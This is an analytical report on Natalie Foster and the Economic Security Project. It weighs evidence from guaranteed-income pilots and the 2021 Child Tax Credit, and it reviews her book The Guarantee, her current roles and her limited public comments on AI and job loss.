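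None of the second-year differences in the table was significant. For distress, West and Castro tested whether recipients' advantage over the control group had grown since the end of the first year. It had not, but the average scores still differed by almost three points. Six months after the payments stopped, that gap had disappeared. West and Castro suggest that $500 may have been too little to offset the pandemic, or that too few people were still answering. By the end, they had lost about 45 percent of the recipients and 65 percent of the control group.

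The employment result attracted the most attention but has the weakest support. SEED's *Employment* reported that full-time work rose from 28 to 40 percent among recipients in the first year, and from 32 to 37 percent in the control group. Foster told Denizen that recipients had found full-time work "at double the rate," and offered this as proof that people would keep working. But the difference between the two increases is seven percentage points, or about seven people in a research group of 100. In the 2023 paper, which used a broader measure of work, the difference was not significant. That comparison included only 111 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect of ten points in either direction.

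Stockton gave no sign that people quit work in large numbers, but it did not show that cash helped them find jobs. In the month the paper came out, the *SEED Fact Sheet* (2023) from Evidence for Action, the program that funded the evaluation, still said that the money "led to shifts from unemployed to employed." The interviews do show how the money could help. One man said he had quit a job to take an internship because he knew the $500 would keep coming.

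### Jackson and the mayors

The organization also helped fund the Magnolia Mother's Trust in Jackson, Mississippi, which Aisha Nyandoro designed and runs. It began in December 2018 by giving 20 Black mothers living in extreme poverty $1,000 a month for a year, and later groups were larger. Foster often tells the story of one mother who could not re-enroll in community college because she owed it $150. She paid the debt out of her first check and finished her training to draw blood. The first group was far too small to measure average effects, but stories like hers were a large part of what the founders wanted from a pilot.

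In June 2020 Tubbs founded Mayors for a Guaranteed Income with 11 members, and Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, gave it $15 million. Chicago and Los Angeles soon announced pilots costing between $24 million and $35 million, mostly paid for with public money. Several cities used federal pandemic relief.

*What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts at least 122 pilots by 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Foster and her colleagues can take much of the credit for the Stockton pilot, which gave other mayors a model. But by May 2019, before most of the pilots began, their grants totaled about $7 million. Mayors, other donors and taxpayers paid nearly all the cost of the pilots that followed.

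### Tax credits and the 2021 expansion

By 2018 the founders had decided that Congress would not pass a UBI soon. They turned to the EITC, which already had support in both parties. The Rockefeller Foundation, one of their funders, described a proposal to pay up to $500 a month to every working adult in a household with less than $50,000 a year. Students and people caring for relatives would count as workers. A later version, the Cost-of-Living Refund, would have reached 64 million households and cost $2.5 trillion over ten years. "There's a sense in some quarters that we're the moderate sellouts," Warren told Wartzman. Foster answered that the movement needed people working on what was possible now as well as what might be possible in ten years.

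According to Economic Security Project Action, two bills introduced in 2018, Kamala Harris's LIFT the Middle Class Act and Rashida Tlaib's BOOST Act, adopted its proposal. Neither became law. The organization also worked on state credits, often joining campaigns that others had started. In California, for example, Golden State Opportunity had helped win a state EITC in 2015, before the Economic Security Project existed.

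The breakthrough came through a different credit, the Child Tax Credit. In March 2021 Congress raised it for that year to $3,600 for each child under six and $3,000 for each older child, and made the full amount available to parents with little or no earnings. From July to December, half the money arrived in monthly payments of $300 or $250 per child. A mother with three children under 18, like Rincon, could get at least $750 a month even if she had no earnings. Foster called this a guaranteed income for families with children. It met the definition at the start of this section, although the payments also reached families with incomes well above the middle.

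Child poverty fell 46 percent, from 9.7 percent in 2020 to 5.2 percent in 2021, by the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts taxes and benefits. The credit accounts for only part of the fall, because stimulus checks also contributed.

Foster hoped that Congress would extend the expansion for a year, because "it's way harder to take something away" once people have it. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of 2021. The Democrats needed all their senators' votes, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia would not vote for the bill containing the extension. Six months of payments had not created the constituency Warren was counting on. Child poverty rose to 12.4 percent in 2022.

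The Economic Security Project campaigned for the expansion and then for its renewal, but it did not invent the policy. Senators Michael Bennet and Sherrod Brown had proposed monthly payments of $300 and $250 per child in 2017, when Foster and her colleagues were still exploring UBI. Foster gave much of the credit to the pandemic, which she said had created a large enough political opening for the idea. The organization is best seen as one member of the coalition that was ready to use that opening.

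### The Antimonopoly Fund

In May 2019 Hughes called on the government to break up Facebook. That October the Economic Security Project started a $10 million Antimonopoly Fund with the Omidyar Network and the Open Society Foundations. The fund gave grants to groups opposing concentrated corporate power in industries such as farming and pharmaceuticals. This work is connected to the campaign for cash payments because a family gains less from a monthly payment if a dominant company can raise prices or hold down wages.

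The fund gave more money to a growing movement. One grantee was the Open Markets Institute, whose former legal director, Lina Khan, became chair of the Federal Trade Commission in June 2021, but she had left the institute before the fund existed.

### What the larger trials found

OpenResearch, which grew out of the experiment Elizabeth Rhodes was leading for Y Combinator, ran a much stronger test than Stockton's. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,000 people who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 who received $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40, and their households had made about $29,900 a year on average. About 96 percent answered the final survey. Rhodes and Altman had both signed the Economic Security Project's founding statement, so the results are unlikely to reflect a wish to discredit the idea.

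In the latest version of the paper, from September 2025, the larger payments reduced the share of participants in the labor market by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points in the first version. Participants worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Participants spent more of the time they gained on leisure than on anything else. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers could rule out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour.

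Participants also reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third. People may get used to the money. The pandemic might explain Stockton's weaker second year, but it is a less convincing explanation here because these payments lasted until late 2023.

These findings contradict the founders' 2016 claim that cash encourages work, but they also do not support the fear that people will stop working. Hours and earnings fell by about 5 or 6 percent, and household income from other sources fell by 29 cents for each dollar of cash. Families were still much better off. They spent most of the money, and *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

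The Economic Security Project titled its press release "New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income's Critical Role in Supporting Families." That fairly describes the extra income but omits the main finding about work. Other supporters have been more restrained. In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, a review for the Jain Family Institute, Landry (2024) called the pilots' results "not particularly sensational" and concluded that the pilots reduced hardship and on average had no appreciable effect on work.

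The American Enterprise Institute's paper helps explain why supporters and critics can read the same pilots so differently. Across 30 randomized trials, cash raised the share of people with jobs by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but in the four trials with at least 500 recipients each, it lowered the share by 3.2 points. A simple average gives a trial with 100 recipients as much weight as one with 1,000. The four large trials deserve more weight because they account for 55 percent of all recipients and because many of the small trials lost track of a large part of their participants.

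The effect on work also varies with the program and its recipients. Vivalt and colleagues cite Baby's First Years, a trial that gave 400 low-income mothers $333 a month and found no effect on whether they worked. In their own trial, the fall in employment was concentrated among people under 30, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, although the researchers treat comparisons between age groups as exploratory. In the two-year results from the City of Alameda's *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), recipients worked about as many hours as the control group, but fewer had full-time jobs and more had part-time ones.

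The evidence for guaranteed income is therefore strongest for the least surprising effect, that poor families with more cash can buy more of what they need. A national program would also differ from every pilot in ways that could increase or reduce how much people work. It would be permanent, taxes would have to fund it, and employers might change wages in response.

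## The guarantee economy: her book, present roles and views on AI

In the years after Stockton, Foster was "head down" on guaranteed income, as she put it in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Building a Guarantee Economy*. She then saw other campaigners gaining ground on housing, health care and college, and brought their causes together in *The Guarantee*, which The New Press published on April 23, 2024. She argues for a "guarantee economy," in which the government "takes responsibility for ensuring that every American's basic needs are met" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2024).

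The idea took shape in a conversation with Darrick Hamilton, an economist at The New School. Hamilton was talking about a new version of the economic bill of rights that Franklin Roosevelt proposed in 1944, which included rights to a job, a decent home and medical care. Hamilton also liked to ask audiences of economists what the purpose of the economy was. His answer was human flourishing, and Foster adopted it.

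### The argument of the book

Foster starts from the premise that the government already guarantees a great deal to investors and businesses. In *In Conversation with Natalie Foster*, an interview with the Washington research group Equitable Growth, she mentions patents, the courts and the rule that shareholders are not liable for a company's debts. The publisher's description on NetGalley (2024), a site for advance copies of books, adds bailouts and bankruptcy protection. Ordinary people have a few guarantees too, such as Social Security and public schools. Foster wants to extend that list, and she answers people who call the idea socialism by saying that it builds on guarantees that already exist.

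Foster borrows the political scientist Suzanne Mettler's term "submerged state" for benefits that Americans rarely see as government aid, such as the tax deduction for mortgage interest. Steve Dubb, who interviewed Foster for Nonprofit Quarterly, had once asked his students at a public university whether they had ever benefited from a public subsidy, and few thought they had.

This premise is a good answer to the claim that government has no business guaranteeing anything, but it is weaker support for the idea that the country can afford the new guarantees. Limited liability costs the Treasury very little in a normal year, while someone has to pay for an apartment or a home health aide every month. Bailouts are a closer comparison, and Foster often returns to 2008, when the government rescued the banks while millions of families lost their homes.

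Her second premise is that the pandemic showed government could do the same for people. Congress sent out stimulus checks and expanded the Child Tax Credit. A national moratorium stopped many evictions, and public agencies bought hotels and gave homeless people rooms with keys. Millions of workers lost their jobs, which in the United States often means losing health insurance too, but Medicaid, the public insurance program for low-income people, covered many of them. The share of Americans without insurance fell to a record low. When Foster worked for Obama, officials had told her that such things were impossible. Canceling student debt, she said, was an idea people in Washington would have "laughed out of the room."

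If the government has the means, the remaining obstacle must be political. Foster's method for overcoming it is to "provoke, legitimize, win." Campaigners raise an idea that sounds absurd, build support for it through research, pilots and respected leaders, and press for a law when they get an opportunity. She likes to quote the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wrote that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas "lying around." Foster thinks the pilots in Stockton and Jackson helped put cash payments among those ideas before 2020.

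### The seven guarantees

In a May 2024 talk at the Aspen Institute, Foster said she had followed seven guarantees because she saw real progress on each, and that the list could grow. The table draws on that talk (Aspen Institute, *The Guarantee*, 2024), interviews with Foster, and reviews of her book.

| Guarantee | What it would mean | An example from Foster |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Protect renters, build more homes and preserve affordable ones | Over 1,000 homes built by the housing authority of Montgomery County, Maryland |
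| Health care | Insurance that does not depend on having a job | The expansion of Medicaid, which 40 states had adopted by 2024 |
| College | A degree without debt | The cancellation of billions of dollars in student loans |
| Dignified work | One job that covers food and rent | Bills to give workers a say in company decisions |
| Family care | Affordable care for children, older people and disabled people, with decent pay for carers | Washington State's public insurance for long-term care |
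| An inheritance | A trust fund at birth, for a home, a degree or a business in adulthood | Connecticut's "baby bonds," created in 2021 |
| An income floor | Regular cash without conditions | The monthly Child Tax Credit payments of 2021 |

Foster considers housing the most important guarantee. The Montgomery County homes are for middle-income residents, and the county keeps them permanently off the speculative market. Tenants can stay even if they get a better job or lose the one they have.

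The inheritance is the newest idea on the list. *The One Way America Can Meaningfully Address Poverty* (2024), an op-ed published in TIME the day the book came out, gives the main reason for it, which is that a white family in Atlanta has 46 times as much wealth as a Black family. Monthly payments that families spend on food and rent would do little to close a gap that large.

Most of these examples are not yet guarantees in the ordinary sense, because people cannot demand the benefit and be sure of getting it. Building 1,000 homes helps only the people who get one, and canceling old loans doesn't help next year's students. The examples show that governments are willing to act in all seven areas, but they are still very far from a right that everyone can use.

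Dignified work is the vaguest of the seven guarantees. At Aspen, the moderator, Maureen Conway, pointed out that guaranteeing a job is very different from guaranteeing a good one. Foster rejected work requirements for benefits and said that people with more security have time to look for better jobs or start businesses. That may be true, but it makes good work a result of the other guarantees rather than something the government promises.

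### Cost, work and the programs that ended

Michael Linden, who interviewed Foster for Equitable Growth and had worked in the White House budget office, asked her how the country would pay for the guarantees. She said people should decide whether to have them before arguing about how, and that the nation "always finds money" for what it thinks important. She suggested a small tax on financial trades and higher taxes on corporations and the very rich. She pointed out that 23 large corporations had paid no tax over five years while making $130 billion in profits.

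That may be a good argument about fairness, but taxing those companies would not raise much money. At the federal rate of 21 percent, they would have paid about $27 billion in five years. The Cost-of-Living Refund, her organization's plan for the income floor, would have cost about $1.25 trillion over the same period, nearly fifty times as much. Taxes on other companies, trading and great fortunes could raise far more, but Foster gave no total cost for the seven guarantees in these interviews. Manuel Pastor, a sociologist who spoke with her at Aspen, was more direct about taxes and called them the one issue that supporters could not avoid.

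Foster answers the worry about growth by arguing that security lets people take risks. New business formation rose 24 percent during the pandemic after decades of decline, and she thinks this happened because people had some savings. The timing fits, but the pandemic also put people out of work and moved a lot of shopping online, so the increase alone cannot show how much the savings mattered. Foster also cites research by Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist, on "lost Einsteins," people who might have become inventors if they had grown up with more opportunity. Parssinen (2024), reviewing *The Guarantee* for Shelf Awareness, reports that, according to the book, innovation would quadruple if everyone innovated at the rate of wealthy white men. Even if the country is wasting that much talent, the figure does not show how much of it guaranteed housing or income would recover.

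Foster relied too heavily on the Stockton pilot for her claims about work. Parssinen took from the book that recipients were more likely to move from part-time to full-time jobs, and Foster told the Aspen audience that people in the pilots "find work at higher rates." The Stockton result was weak, and later in 2024 the much larger OpenResearch trial found that cash somewhat reduced employment. Foster can still argue that the extra security is worth a small fall in work, which is different from arguing that there is no trade-off.

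The hardest objection is that most of the pandemic programs ended. When Linden asked whether it worried her that Congress had not made the Child Tax Credit permanent, Foster replied, "Yet, Michael, yet." She noted that states run by both parties had since passed their own child tax credits. In Capital & Main's *Reimagining Economic Possibilities After the Pandemic*, she said that the monthly checks stopped just as parents were beginning to count on them. She contrasted this with the Affordable Care Act, which Donald Trump failed to repeal because it was already making a difference in people's lives, and with Alaska's dividend, which has survived governors of both parties.

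These comparisons suggest that a program can become hard to end once people have relied on it for several years. But a new program first has to last that long, and the 2021 credit did not have the votes to continue. Inflation then made spending harder to defend, a problem Foster discussed on *The Realignment*, a politics podcast, in April 2024. By May, four states had also barred cities from using public money for guaranteed income pilots. Foster took the bans as proof that opponents considered the idea serious. But campaigners defeated a similar ban in Texas in 2025, and that October the Economic Security Project announced that Cook County, which includes Chicago, had put a permanent guaranteed income program in its proposed budget.

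Chin, in *Provoke. Legitimize. Win. A Review of The Guarantee*, concedes that Congress would not have passed the pandemic measures without a crisis, but argues that the crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2008 crash produced nothing similar for ordinary families. This is a fair point for Foster's view that ideas had changed in between, but governments in 2020 were ordering businesses to close, which made it much easier to justify paying people who could not work. Chin wanted Foster to write more about how the right was changing. He is a community organizer in Maine and was on the board of the Economic Security Project's sister organization by late 2024, so his praise is not clearly independent.

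The other reviews were short and friendly. Kirkus Reviews called the book "cogent" and "evenhanded," though it also reported Foster's view that opposition to the guarantees is racist. Foster relies here on Heather McGhee, her old collaborator, who has described how white politicians filled in public swimming pools rather than integrate them. Capital & Main asked whether blaming white resistance would make it harder to win a majority. Foster thought naming the problem would help people of different races work together. She gave no evidence for this, and this kind of history will not satisfy a voter who worries mainly about taxes.

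### Economic security and democracy

By 2026 Foster was arguing for guarantees mainly as a way to defend democracy. In her keynote speech at that year's Michigan League for Public Policy forum, she cited a GenForward poll in which 53 percent of young people were more concerned about their family's finances than about their own democratic rights (Michigan Advance, *Michigan League for Public Policy Forum examines how inequality breeds gaps*, April 30, 2026). She called this "the single greatest threat to our democracy," because it meant that many people saw democracy as a luxury.

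She had described the connection in 2024 as a spiral. People who work several jobs have little time for politics, so they have less influence, get a smaller share of the economy and trust government less. Guarantees would reverse this by giving people time to take part. In Michigan she also called for building new institutions, containing autocratic power, and spreading governing power more widely so that opponents cannot easily undo the gains. She gave Social Security and the National Labor Relations Board as earlier examples, calling them "power shifts" as well as programs.

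The poll is weaker evidence than Foster made it sound, because someone can worry more about rent than about voting rights and still care a great deal about both. The spiral is plausible, but the lapsed Child Tax Credit payments are not an encouraging example. Micheal Davis Jr., who runs a Michigan voting rights group and spoke on the panel after her, said, "It's not really a policy fight, it's a fight for power."

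### Her present roles

Foster is no longer president of the Economic Security Project. Its news page still called her president on October 7, 2025, but its 2026 team page lists her as a co-founder and board member, with no staff job. The Michigan report in April 2026 called her only a co-founder, so she probably gave up the presidency between October 2025 and that spring. The organization does not appear to have announced or explained the change, and there is no sign that Foster has taken a new full-time post. Taylor Jo Isenberg remains executive director. Chris Hughes is now board chair, a post that Dorian Warren held in late 2024, according to an earlier version of the team page.

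Foster's Bluesky profile still listed her in November 2025 as a senior fellow at the Aspen Institute's Future of Work Initiative, where she had worked on portable benefits. The Aspen Institute's biography also lists her on the boards of Next River, Liberation in a Generation, Higher Ground Labs and the California Budget and Policy Center, and Aspen Ideas added Change.org's global foundation in 2024. The Aspen Institute biography predates her book, so some of those board seats may have changed. It still lists her as president, as do the pages of Nonprofit Quarterly, the writers' retreat Mesa Refuge and her publisher.

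### What Foster has said about AI

Foster has said little in public about AI. At Aspen in 2024 she mentioned "the age of AI" in passing, as one more reason to build an economy around human flourishing. She also discussed AI, the pandemic, the cost of living and California politics with May Boeve in a 2026 episode of the podcast *How We Build This*.

Her fullest comments are in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (July 2025). The article was about technology executives who expect AI to replace most workers and suggest a universal basic income as the remedy. Foster described an income floor as "a trampoline" from which people could "jump up" and live on their own terms, rather than a net that catches them. She warned that without bold policies, the future would bring deep economic uncertainty. She also said that a few powerful companies were shaping AI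 without regulation, so the country needed rules for concentrated markets as well as social programs. She said that "we have the blueprints for how to do it" and "just need the political will."

Foster credits the trampoline image to Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist, and had already used it in 2024 to answer people who called guarantees handouts. It suits a worker who loses one job and needs a few months to find or train for another. If AI left far fewer jobs, an income floor would have to provide much more. American guaranteed-income pilots have usually paid no more than $1,000 a month, which is not enough to replace a salary.

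Michael Tubbs, the former mayor of Stockton, went further in the same article, saying that AI gets its value from everyone's data, so everyone should own a stake in it. In 2024 Foster had praised Alaska's fund, which invests oil royalties and pays every resident a yearly dividend, as a way to share "commonly owned wealth," but she does not seem to have proposed such a fund for AI. Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, raised the problem that people also get community and identity from work, which neither cash nor dividends would provide.

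In March 2025, Elon Musk was promoting a "DOGE dividend," checks that would be funded by his cuts to the federal government. Foster wrote on Bluesky that there was "no bigger fan of direct cash than me," but that the dividend was a scam.

The Economic Security Project has a much more detailed position on AI than Foster does. Its California arm co-sponsored SB 53, the state law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. In April 2026 Becky Chao, the organization's director of policy and research, published a policy paper that Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026) describes. Chao called for an income floor, direct cash payments and stronger unemployment insurance for people who lose work to AI. She also wanted action against monopolies, limits on the surveillance of workers,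 and protection from higher electricity bills caused by data centers. The income floor and the concern about monopolies match what Foster had said the year before.

In February 2026, Chris Hughes argued against the motion in Open to Debate's *Will AI Make Work Obsolete?* (2026). Foster was not a speaker.

OpenAI published its own proposals in the same month as Chao's paper, including a public wealth fund to give more people a share of the growth from AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the Economic Security Project's founding statement ten years earlier. Teri Olle, who directs the project's California arm, told Politico that she had not yet seen OpenAI support the kinds of policies it was suggesting.
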